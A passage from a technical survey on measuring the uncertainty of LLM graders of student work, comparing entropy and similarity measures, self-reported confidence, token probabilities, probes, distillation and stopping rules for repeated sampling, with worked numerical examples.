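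For example, suppose a grader gives the same grade four times and its rationales have a mean similarity of 0.5. The fifth call returns a different grade, with a rationale whose similarity to each of the others is 0.4. The average-degree measure moves from 0.50 to 0.54, a change of 8%. Categorical entropy goes from 0 to 0.50. That is a large jump, but it is also the first sign that the grader might disagree with itself. (The relative change from zero is undefined, and Li and colleagues' definition has no rule for it.)

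Other measures change with the number of samples even when the pattern of disagreement does not. If all k rationales have the same similarity s to one another, λ₂ equals k × s, so the eigenvalue measure is 1/(k × s). It falls by 33%, 25% and 20% as the number of samples rises from two to three, three to four, and four to five. If every rationale has a different meaning, semantic entropy equals ln k and rises by 58%, 26% and 16% over the same steps. Dividing each measure by its expected value for that number of samples would remove these shifts, so both measures' poor results come partly from their formulas.

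The correlation between orders avoids the problem of scale and matters more to someone who flags the most uncertain items. But each step compares overlapping sets of samples, which raises the correlation. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader has the same chance of passing every item, so there is no real order to find. The share of passes in the first four calls still has a correlation of 0.89 with the share in the first five, because four of the five calls are the same. The shares from two separate sets of five calls would have a correlation of zero.

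Small changes as calls are added do not show that an estimate is near its final value either. On the 0–3 example item from the section on statistical theory, the average entropy estimate rises only from 0.53 with four calls to 0.58 with five, although the true entropy is 0.85. No run in the benchmark used more than five samples, so the benchmark cannot show how far any measure was from its long-run value. A stronger test would give each item two separate sets of five calls and compare the two resulting rankings.

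Even if we accept the stability ranks, the trade-off is small. Switching from categorical entropy to word overlap with average degree improves the average rank for stable order by 0.65 but worsens the average rank for detecting wrong grades by 2.26. Semantic entropy came last on all three criteria, so it offers no trade-off. Stability depended strongly on the grader, and Li and colleagues advise retesting it for each new model.

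### Explanations and human disagreement

*Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semantic entropy predicts where two human graders will disagree. Answers they disagree on may deserve a second look whatever grade the model gives.

The researchers used 2,750 short student answers, 275 from each of ten question sets, each scored by two people. GPT-4 wrote six explanations for each answer at temperature 1, each at most 30 words long. GPT-4 then judged, at temperature 0, which explanations implied one another, and the researchers computed the entropy of the resulting groups. They measured human disagreement as the difference between the two people's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

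Semantic entropy correlated only weakly with human disagreement (0.172), accounting for about 3% of its variation. It identified answers where the two people differed by more than 0.4 with an AUROC of 0.598. Average entropy was 0.42 where they differed by at most 0.2, 0.58 where they differed by more than 0.2 and up to 0.5, and 0.84 where they differed by more than 0.5, but the last group had only 63 answers.

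The link between the explanations and human disagreement also depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.218 in biology and 0.206 in English, but close to zero in English language arts (0.010) and science (−0.001).

Iyer and colleagues also report a stronger correlation on questions that rely on a source, such as a reading passage or diagram (0.218, from 2,200 answers), than on questions without one (0.109, from 550 answers). The two correlations appear to be swapped. The paper gives a p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ for the correlation of 0.218, which fits 550 answers; with 2,200 answers it would be below 10⁻²³. The p-value for 0.109 fits 2,200 answers. The paper also reports the same correlation of 0.218, with the same p-value, for biology, which had 550 answers. If the correlations are swapped, explanations tracked human disagreement better on questions without a source.

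Two of the paper's examples show how explanations can mislead. On a reading question about koalas and pandas, the human scores matched exactly, but the entropy was 1.33, which corresponds to four groups of sizes two, two, one and one. One explanation was that the student made no comparison to pythons, and another was that the student mentioned diets without contrasting them. These describe much the same fault and could support the same low grade. On a question about stretching plastics, the humans disagreed, but the explanations were identical, so the entropy was zero.

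Iyer and colleagues did not test whether the spread of GPT-4's scores, which were available from the same sampling, would have predicted human disagreement as well as the explanations did. The study therefore leaves open whether the explanations were worth comparing. They list this test as future work. They also used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to group them, so the groups depend on which differences GPT-4 treats as important.

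They also did not test whether GPT-4 made more errors when entropy was high. Its average score exactly matched the first human's on 51.8% of answers and the second's on 53.8%. Exact matching is a strict test because the average of several whole-number scores is often a fraction. They cite higher accuracy in biology as further evidence that entropy works better there, but the accuracy figures are calculated from the scores alone, without using entropy.

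### Choosing a measure for a handful of calls

Counting the grades is the sensible starting point when the grader is called about five times. Categorical entropy, which is computed from those counts, did best on average in Li and colleagues' benchmark and kept the order of items fairly stable. Iyer and colleagues did not compare semantic entropy with a measure based on the grades, so their study gives no reason to prefer it.

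On a pass-or-fail scale, entropy, the agreement rate and the gap all rank items in the same order, since each depends only on the size of the majority. On longer scales the rankings can differ, which may explain entropy's small lead. Li and colleagues found strong correlations among all four measures, so adding a second count-based measure is unlikely to help.

The rationales may be most useful for items on which every grade agrees. In the earlier example of unanimous items, 48% of the pairs with one right and one wrong grade were tied, which limited the AUROC to 0.64. If using the rationales ranked the wrong grade higher in 60% of those tied pairs, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the limit would rise to about 0.69.

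Some evidence for this approach comes from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, on which Wang and colleagues found that 100 of 746 unanimous votes (13.4%) were wrong. They scored these votes by how much the rationales supported one another and by whether the model kept its answer after reading counter-evidence. The system used this score to decide when to abstain, and it answered about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The counter-evidence test requires eight more answers per question, and the result does not show how much the rationales contributed on their own. Nobody seems to have tested the same combination on unanimous grades.

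Average similarity breaks ties better than semantic entropy because it still varies when every rationale is different. Measuring similarity by word overlap takes the least compute and ranked highest in Li and colleagues' benchmark. For a strong grader, it makes sense to compare word overlap with entailment on a sample of human-graded answers before choosing, since the better measure may depend on the question.

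The same human grades can turn a measure's values into probabilities of error, which Li and colleagues' rankings do not provide. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, using science answers that the open model gpt-oss-20b marked as right or wrong. They sampled the model at five temperatures and measured how often its verdicts matched its main grade. After calibration on the human grades for 10% of the 4,562 answers, this agreement had an ECE of 0.029, compared with the average of 0.229 that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found for other models on student answers. But the error was still 0.279 in the worst confidence bin, so a threshold in such a range could flag far too many or far too few answers.

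## Experiments that replace many calls with one

All the measures described so far need several calls per item. Other methods estimate a grader's uncertainty from a single call, but some require more access to the model than most providers give, and some require work that people have already graded.

### What each method needs

The simplest method is *self-reported confidence*, in which the grader is prompted to output a confidence rating along with the grade. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a whole number c from 1 to 10 and converted it to (c − 1)/9, so a 9 became 0.89. The method works with any model that returns text.

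*Token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the token containing its verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues added up the probabilities of every form of the chosen word, such as "yes" and "Yes", among the 20 most likely tokens. On a longer scale, a user can take the probabilities of all the ratings, as *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) did for answers about images. According to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), many providers hide these probabilities, including Anthropic for every Claude model as of March 2026.

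A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers fit the weights on items with known correct verdicts, so that the sum predicts whether the grader is right. In practice, the user has to run an open model on their own hardware to get the activations.

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the answers that a larger model gives when sampled repeatedly. The larger model is sampled only during training. After that, the small model estimates the uncertainty of each new answer.

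| Method | Access to the grader | Items with known correct verdicts | Calls per new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Text only | None | N |
| Self-reported confidence | Text only | None | 1 |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | 1 |
| Linear probe | Internal activations | 4,000 in the main study | 1 |
| Distillation | Text only | None | 1, plus a run of the small model |

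### Self-report against five votes

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared self-reported confidence and token probability with repeated sampling, where confidence was the agreement rate over five calls. They tested seven graders with 4 to 120 billion parameters on roughly 22,750 student answers from three datasets: RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (short answers about electric circuits).

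| Method | Calls | ECE | AUROC, three smaller models | AUROC, four larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 1 | 0.166 | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.235 | 0.566 | 0.640 |
| Repeated sampling | 5 | 0.229 | 0.569 | 0.551 |

Self-report had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, for both the smaller and the larger models. It was less consistently the best at ranking errors, where token probability did better for the larger models on RiceChem and SciEntsBank. Token probability also gave the highest AUROC of any single model, 0.728. But on average, all three methods had an AUROC not far above 0.5, the level of chance.

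Sampling was poorly calibrated because its confidence scores were too high. All five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, four in 6.1%, and three in 4.5%, so the average confidence was 0.97, but the majority verdicts were right only about 74% of the time. That gap of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.229. Subtracting 0.23 from every score would remove most of the calibration error at no cost, but it would not help find the wrong grades.

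The raw self-reported scores were not very informative either. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Self-report averaged 0.223, sampling 0.241 and token probability 0.244. The graders were right 74% of the time, so assigning a confidence of 0.74 to every item would score 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, better than any of the three. The best-calibrated grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.180 with self-report, about what a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy would score.

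The high scores also make it hard to choose a threshold. Among the self-report and token-probability scores, 86% were above 0.8, so a cut-off at 0.5 would flag very little. With sampling, a school that accepts errors in at most 10% of its automated grades could automate less than 0.5% of answers on every dataset, because most answers tie at full agreement and too many of those grades are wrong. With self-report and the larger models, it could automate more, but the share depended heavily on the dataset: 31% on SciEntsBank, 17% on Beetle and 4% on RiceChem.

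### After recalibration with human grades

Cong and colleagues found their low ECE for sampling on one of the same datasets, SciEntsBank, with one of the same seven graders. In their study, sampling was also better calibrated than self-report. The main difference is that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores, while Cong and colleagues calibrated theirs on human grades by *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw scores into probabilities.

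| Score after Platt scaling | ECE | Largest error in any confidence bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.051 | 0.259 | 0.194 |
| Token probability | 0.096 | 0.221 | 0.218 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.186 |
| All three, plus answer length | 0.066 | 0.155 | 0.172 |
| All three, plus answer length and ambiguity | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.138 |

Platt scaling removes a constant excess of confidence, which was the main problem with sampling in the earlier study. After this correction, sampling performs slightly better than self-report, though it used five extra calls per answer.

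The numbers in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Cong and colleagues converted every score into the probability that the *student's answer* was correct. If a grader is 90% sure an answer is wrong, its score becomes 0.1. Their ECE compares these probabilities with the share of answers that people marked correct, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared confidence with the grader's accuracy. Because 42% of the answers were correct, a baseline that predicts 42% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.244.

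The last two rows of the table come from a classifier that combines all the scores. For its ambiguity measure, Cong and colleagues grouped the human-graded answers by similarity of meaning and measured how mixed the human grades were within each group, so the measure doesn't depend on the grader. A new answer gets the value of the nearest group. Adding this measure lowered the Brier score by 0.034, while sampling and self-report differed by only 0.008. Accuracy was 70.4% on the whole set and about 90% after they set aside the 40% of answers with the least confident scores. The combined score still needs the repeated calls, and Cong and colleagues did not test the ambiguity measure with self-report alone.

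### Where the token probability comes from

Token probability had the worst ECE and Brier score in that study. Cong and colleagues suggest that it mainly reflects how settled the decision already is when the model writes the label. But their formula takes the probability of the label directly after the prompt, without the reasoning that led to the grade. That probability may therefore describe how the model would grade without reasoning, rather than how the tested grader behaves.

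The text before a verdict can greatly affect how well the verdict's token probability works as a measure of confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt used to measure the answer's token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined which method did better on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better method changed with the prompt by more than chance could explain.

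Token probabilities can be useless even when read from the right place in the output. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, had GPT-4.1-mini check AI-written summaries and other claims against source texts and return its verdict in JSON. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Their AUROC was 0.371 on SummEval, a set of news summaries, which is worse than chance, and 0.523 on FEVER, a set of factual claims. A likely reason is, again, that the model had already settled on its verdict in the written analysis. On Indeed's own data, however, token probability beat stated confidence on three of the four criteria for which they tested both, so users need to check how well token probability works on their own task.

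VERDI, an alternative to repeated sampling, looks for signs that a verdict is unreliable in the analysis the grader already writes. It measures how many of the steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the checked claims are divided, and how many of the quotations appear in the source. A small statistical model, trained on items with known verdicts, combines these measures with features such as length and the number of hedging words. On 500 FEVER claims, VERDI's AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.582 for a method that samples five lines of reasoning. On 500 summaries the difference was much smaller, 0.667 against 0.652.

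Under VERDI, a sound analysis can look inconsistent. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a text fails if any claim in it is false. The grader confirms two claims, finds the third fabricated and correctly fails the text, but two of the three steps seem to support passing it. Wrong verdicts also often looked consistent with their analyses. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

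### Linear probes against ten votes

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested probes on graders that choose the better of two AI answers. For each grader, they trained a probe on the activations from a middle layer at the last token, after the grader had written its reasoning. They used 4,000 comparisons with known correct verdicts and minimised the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. When the verdict is wrong, the penalty is 0.81 if the probe predicted 0.9 and 0.36 if it predicted 0.6.

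The researchers compared the probe with stated confidence and with the agreement rate over ten calls. They had tried 5 to 30 calls and several temperatures, and for most models sampling was best calibrated with ten calls at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the average ECE over six Llama and Qwen graders.

| Method | Calls | Correctness | Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
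| Linear probe | 1 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Self-reported confidence | 1 | 0.134 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.040 |
| Repeated sampling | 10 | 0.165 | 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.082 |

The probe was trained on comparisons from the same two collections as the first two test sets. One collection has pairs with one objectively correct answer, and the other has pairs for which people had stated a preference. On those two test sets, the probe was much better calibrated than sampling and used about a tenth of the computation. It was still better calibrated than sampling on JudgeBench, which it had not been trained on, but it was the worst calibrated of the methods on RewardBench.

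RewardBench was much easier for these graders, which were right on about 88% of its items, compared with 64% of the preference items. A probe trained on harder material gives scores that are too low for an easier set like this, while self-reported confidence, which is usually too high, happens to be close to the actual accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that cautious scores are desirable in fields such as medicine, where a confident mistake is harmful. In a school, cautious scores would also send more correct grades to human markers. Recalibrating the probe on a few hundred items from the new set would probably fix much of the problem.

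The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe was trained on known verdicts. Cong and colleagues' results suggest that sampling and self-report would have been much better calibrated with the same data. AUROC is a fairer test, since it depends only on the order of the scores. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.616 over seven graders, compared with 0.607 for semantic entropy and 0.604 for stated confidence. With 620 items, the standard error for a single grader is about 0.025. The probe was hardly any better at finding wrong verdicts, so its advantage was almost entirely in calibration.

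### Why the winner changes

Self-report was also better calibrated than sampling on average in this study, but not for every grader. The next table shows the ECE for some of the exceptions and for two cases in which self-report was clearly better.

| Grader and test set | Self-reported confidence | Ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, preference | 0.194 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, correctness | 0.152 | 0.103 |
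| Llama Scout, correctness | 0.160 | 0.294 |
| Qwen 32B, coding only | 0.233 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 32B, mathematics only | 0.036 | 0.290 |

The last two rows are for the same grader, Qwen, but a different method wins on each subject. Qwen was right on 67% of the coding items and 96% of the mathematics items. The four values are about what one would expect if its agreement rate averaged roughly two thirds on both subjects and its stated confidence averaged roughly 0.91. The agreement rate would then be close to the coding accuracy, and the stated confidence close to the mathematics accuracy, even if neither score changed much with the difficulty of the items. When researchers compare raw scores, the winner may be the method whose usual score is closest to the grader's accuracy on that dataset.

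The calibration of repeated sampling also depends on the number of calls and the temperature. Radharapu and colleagues found that calibration was worst at a temperature of 0, where the calls seldom disagree. Graders tended to become more overconfident beyond ten calls. The reason is unclear, since adding calls should reduce the upward bias in the agreement rate. Cong and colleagues spread their samples over temperatures from 0.2 to 1, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used 0.6 to 0.7, so even their agreement rates measure slightly different things.

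The way a grader is asked for its confidence can also affect how well calibrated that confidence is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test on 490 pairs of AI answers in which the grader stated the probability that the first answer was better. The average error across confidence bins, weighted equally regardless of size, was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Even with the lower average, the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated in one range. When the grader stated about 69%, the first answer won only 46% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that good calibration of one kind of confidence doesn't imply good calibration of another.

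The same method can rank best or worst depending on the metric. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories, a task close to grading on a fixed scale. They measured the area under the *accuracy–rejection curve*, which shows how accuracy on the remaining items rises as a user rejects the least confident ones. Agreement over four samples ranked first of five methods when the curve was drawn one way, with an area of 0.808, and last when it was drawn another way, with 0.683.

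The difference comes from ties. Suppose 90% of items get unanimous votes and 75% of those votes are right. A user can accept all the unanimous items, with 75% accuracy, or accept nothing, which counts as 100% accuracy by convention. A straight line between these two points suggests an average accuracy of 87.5% over that range, but no threshold there achieves more than 75% without rejecting every item. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore recommend a curve that stays flat between thresholds.

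Self-reported confidence has a milder form of the same problem. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95%. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the reviews, but exceeding 98% accuracy meant rejecting 39.7%, because no threshold was available in between.

Token probabilities, where available, can make stated confidence more fine-grained. Suppose a model writes "95", but gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The average first digit is 8.7 and the average second digit is 4, so the confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. On the film reviews, this method passed 98% accuracy after rejecting only 28.1% of them. Its AUROC averaged 0.670 over four datasets, compared with 0.661 for ordinary stated confidence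 and 0.573 for agreement over four samples.

### When sampling is still worth its price

Sampling is practical because it works even on the newest closed models and without any human grades. Users who cannot set a model's temperature can still send it the same item repeatedly at the default setting, and the grades can vary, as they did when Hajizada and colleagues graded notebooks with gpt-5. Users can also do this with GPT-5.4-mini, although Qi and colleagues describe voting on that model as impossible because OpenAI does not let users set the temperature while reasoning is on.

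Self-report is just as easy to obtain and costs much less, so sampling is worthwhile only if it adds information that self-report lacks. It did for the Qwen and GPT-OSS graders above, and slightly in Cong and colleagues' study after recalibration. A user can also collect both at once by asking for a confidence score on every call. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the average stated confidence over four samples had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.573 for counting the votes. A single stated confidence already reached 0.661, so the three extra calls added little.

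A sensible test for a new grader is therefore to collect two confidence scores on a few hundred human-graded items, one by asking the grader for its confidence and one from repeated calls. The user can recalibrate both scores on half the items and compare their AUROC and Brier scores on the other half. If the user has no human grades, the studies on student work give little reason to pay for five calls just to get a confidence score.

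### Paying for the samples once

Distillation could in principle keep the information from repeated sampling with only one call. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on question answering in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. They collected ten responses from a large model to each of 100 prompts and trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate them. During training, a second small model classified responses as originals or imitations, which pushed the first model to produce closer imitations.

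To assess a new answer, the small model processes the question and the large model's answer, and a program examines the scores the small model gives to the possible tokens at each position. Uncertainty is high where the scores are both low and spread over many candidates. For answers from GPT-4, the AUROC averaged 0.732 over three datasets, 18% higher than for the best method based on repeated sampling.

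Most of that gain may not come from imitation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same small model had an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-4's answers before training and 0.808 after it, while the best sampling method reached 0.661. Cui and colleagues also kept the responses that agreed best with one another, so their training data left out much of the disagreement that repeated sampling is meant to measure.

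*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small estimator to predict the whole spread of meanings among a model's sampled answers, without using any correct answers. The estimator did about as well as sampling on several families of models, though it did not clearly beat specialised probes on any task.

Nobody seems to have tested distillation on grades, although a short grading scale should make it easier, because the small model would only need to predict the share of calls that return each grade. If training took 1,000 calls, as in Cui and colleagues' study, and one call then replaced five for each item, the calls saved would equal those used in training after 250 items. A new exam with different questions might require new training. Even a perfect imitation would show no uncertainty when the grader gives the same wrong grade on every call.

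## Stopping rules and their tests on recorded samples

Grading every item the same number of times wastes calls on items that get the same grade each time. A *stopping rule* sets when to stop grading an item, based on the grades it has received so far. Researchers developed these rules for majority voting on reasoning questions, where a model often answers each question 40 times.

### The Beta rule

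Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) proposed a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, and later papers build on it or use it as a baseline. The rule uses only v1 and v2, the vote counts of the most common and second most common grades so far. Let θ be the leading grade's long-run share of the calls that return one of these two grades. Before any votes, the rule treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so after the votes θ has a Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half is above 95%.

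After n unanimous votes, the part of the distribution above one half is 1 − 0.5^(n + 1). This is 93.8% for three votes and 96.9% for four, so four are enough to stop. Each vote for the runner-up increases the number of votes needed.

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes needed for the leading grade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 |

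The rule ignores votes for any third grade, so a 6–1–1 split also stops it.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems with three models. It cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed an average of 10.0 samples instead of 40 and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed an average of 21.7 samples.

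In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) use a similar Bayesian criterion that assigns some probability to answers the model has not yet given. On a fixed grading scale, their prior becomes the Dirichlet prior from the section on statistical theory.

### Stopping when a window agrees

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), which divides the calls into windows, usually of five. ESC stops when all the answers in one window agree and returns that answer. If this doesn't happen before the budget runs out, it returns the majority answer across all the samples.

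On GSM8K, GPT-4 needed 8.0 samples on average instead of 40, with no change in accuracy. With windows of eight, it needed 42.4 instead of 64 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Across the three models and six benchmarks, accuracy fell by at most 0.19 points.

Unlike the Beta rule, ESC checks each window separately. Suppose the first two windows each contain four 2s and one 3, and the third contains five 3s. ESC returns 3, although 2 leads eight votes to seven.

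Li, Yuan and colleagues calculate that a unanimous window of eight has at most a 0.2% chance of showing the wrong leader. The same formula gives 1.3% for a window of five. These bounds apply to a single window, but a run of 40 calls has eight windows of five. If a grader passes an item on 55% of calls and fails it on 45%, all five calls in a window fail it 1.8% of the time, but ESC stops on "fail" in about 12% of 40-call runs. The Beta rule does little better on this item, stopping on "fail" within 40 calls about 11% of the time.

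### Why repeated checks cause errors

A significance test limits the risk of error at one sample size chosen in advance. A program that checks after every call and stops at the first convincing lead is more likely to stop on a lead that arose by chance. The effect is clearest for a pass-or-fail grader split exactly 50/50, because neither verdict is more likely than the other. The table shows how often the Beta rule would still declare a leading verdict for such a grader.

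| Calls | One check, after the last call | A check after every call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 22.3% |
| 20 | 11.5% | 33.0% |
| 40 | 8.1% | 42.0% |

If the true pass rates in a set of pass-or-fail items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with a 95% threshold the leading verdict is the grader's more common one on at least 95% of the items where sampling stops, however often the program checks. The errors are concentrated on items with pass rates near one half.

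### Rules that stay valid at every check

An *anytime-valid* rule keeps its error limit no matter when or how often the program checks. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stakes half the money on each call, betting that a 3 is more common than a 2. A 3 multiplies the money by 1.5, a 2 multiplies it by 0.5, and any other grade leaves it unchanged. If the 3 is no more common than the 2, the bet is fair at best, so the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of *ever* reaching $20 to 1 in 20. A program can therefore check the balance after every call and stop as soon as it reaches $20.

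On a four-point scale, the leading grade has to win such a bet against each of the other three grades. Keeping the total risk at 5% raises the target to 3/0.05, or $60. With half the money staked each time, reaching that target takes 11 votes if they are unanimous and 13 if one dissents, compared with 4 and 7 under the Beta rule. The actual method averages over several stakes, because the best stake depends on the size of the lead.

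Two other anytime-valid rules differ in what they certify. The Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) certifies that the leading answer has an absolute majority, while CITE (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies only that one answer is more common than any other. If a grader's long-run shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, only CITE can eventually certify the first grade. CITE also guards against a common answer that has not yet appeared, which is unnecessary when the rubric lists every grade.

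CITE requires the user to choose which answer to test before seeing the data. In grading, the first call could supply the grade and later calls could test it.

In simulations, CITE made no false certifications. Ota and colleagues also tested it on real model outputs by naming the second most common answer as the target. The highest false-certification rate of any method was 5.2%, which exceeds the 5% limit by an amount within simulation error. On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room cases, CITE certified the leading answer of the model Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it took about 234 samples.

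Huang and colleagues measured how the number of calls depends on the lead. Their own rule, ASC-D, uses the model's probabilities for every possible answer at the end of each line of reasoning. The table compares ASC-D with a version of CITE that uses only the votes, in a simulation with four answers and a 5% error limit.

| Long-run shares | Average calls, votes only | Average calls, answer probabilities |
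|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 15% | 908 | 188 |
| 45%, 25%, 15%, 15% | 232 | 46 |
| 50%, 20%, 15%, 15% | 110 | 27 |
| 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 72 | 21 |

Certifying an answer takes far more calls than making a good guess. For the shares in the second row, a plain majority vote over about 45 calls would pick the right answer 95% of the time. CITE takes 232 calls because it must also establish that the lead is real, without knowing its size in advance. ASC-D needs far fewer calls but works only where the answer probabilities are available.

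### A budget and the option to refuse

Most of these rules return an answer even if the budget runs out before the evidence is clear. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the option to refuse to answer. It tracks the gap between the two most common answers and subtracts a margin of error. Once the result passes a set minimum, BARS keeps sampling until it gets a long enough run of identical answers, then returns the majority answer across all its samples. If the gap is still unclear at a set point, BARS refuses to answer, unless it calculates that the remaining budget is enough to make the gap clear.

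One version of BARS has a proven error limit, but it needs about 2,000 samples to establish that a true gap of 0.4 is large enough. The practical version uses a margin of two standard errors and has no proven limit. In simulations with a budget of 200 samples, it answered 97% of questions with a gap of 0.4, after about 39 samples on average. With a gap of 0.05, it refused most questions, and 19% to 37% of the answers it gave were wrong across the budgets that Liu and colleagues tried.

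They also ran the practical version on stored answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B, using 16 answers to each of 80 GSM8K questions and 80 MATH questions. The table gives counts calculated from their percentages.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average samples per question | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Questions answered | 65 | 40 |
| Wrong answers among these | 4 | 7 |
| Questions refused | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong majorities among these | 5 | 14 |

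A refusal could flag a question for human review. On GSM8K, BARS would have flagged 19% of the questions and caught 5 of the 9 errors. On MATH, it would have flagged half the questions and caught 14 of the 21 errors, while a random half would contain 10 or 11 on average. The samples are small, and Liu and colleagues note that the gain in accuracy on the answered questions is not statistically established.

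On the same stored answers, ESC with windows of four used an average of 6.3 samples on GSM8K and 8.7 on MATH, and was as accurate as a majority vote over all 16 samples. MMC used an average of 15.8 on both, so it hardly ever stopped early.

### Fewer samples through confidence or a second format

Some rules try to get more evidence from each sample. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) weights each sampled answer by a confidence score c. After each sample, it multiplies the sampled answer's score by c and every other answer's score by (1 − c)/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers. Sampling stops when one answer's share of the total score reaches a threshold.

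On five reasoning benchmarks, the most efficient practical version of CGES cut the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. It did worst on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It used 12.4 samples there and lost 2.1 points of accuracy, about as much as ESC and the Beta rule.

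The poor result on GPQA suggests that CGES could also do poorly at grading. On a four-point scale, two matching grades, each with a confidence of 0.8, give that grade 98% of the total score. Most of the confidence scores that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues collected from graders were at least 0.8, so with a threshold of 95%, CGES would often stop after two calls whether the grade was right or wrong.

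Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, had models solve each problem once in words and once by writing a program. If the two answers matched, sampling stopped. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of the problems, and the average was 4.3 samples per problem. Accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for a majority vote over 40 written solutions. Stopping when the first two written solutions matched was less accurate, probably because two solutions in the same format are more likely to contain the same mistake.

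The model can still make the same mistake in both formats. In one case, it treated a recurring pay rise as a single one in both. A version for grading might compare an overall grade with a total that a program adds up from separate verdicts on each rubric criterion. This could catch mistakes in applying the rubric, but both grades would be wrong if the model misread the rubric itself.

### Settling a grade and measuring uncertainty

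All these rules stop sampling once there is enough evidence about which grade leads, but someone who flags items needs to know the dissent rate. The Beta rule stops after four unanimous votes, whether the grader never varies or dissents on one call in five. By the bound for unanimous samples, four such votes are compatible with a dissent rate as high as 53%.

A rule for flagging items would have to base its decision to stop on the dissent rate itself. Suppose a school wants to flag items with a dissent rate above 20%. The program can start by treating every dissent rate as equally plausible, as the Beta rule does with θ, and stop when 95% of the updated distribution lies on one side of 20%. The table compares how many calls this rule needs to clear an item with how many the Beta rule needs to settle its grade, assuming that any dissenting calls all return the same grade.

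| Dissenting calls | Calls to settle the grade | Calls to clear the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 29 |

The two rules use the most calls on opposite kinds of item. The Beta rule stops soonest on unanimous items and continues longest on evenly split ones. The flagging rule can flag an item after six calls if the grades split 3–3, but it needs at least 13 calls to clear one. Since most items get unanimous grades, the flagging rule would use most of its calls confirming that those items are safe.

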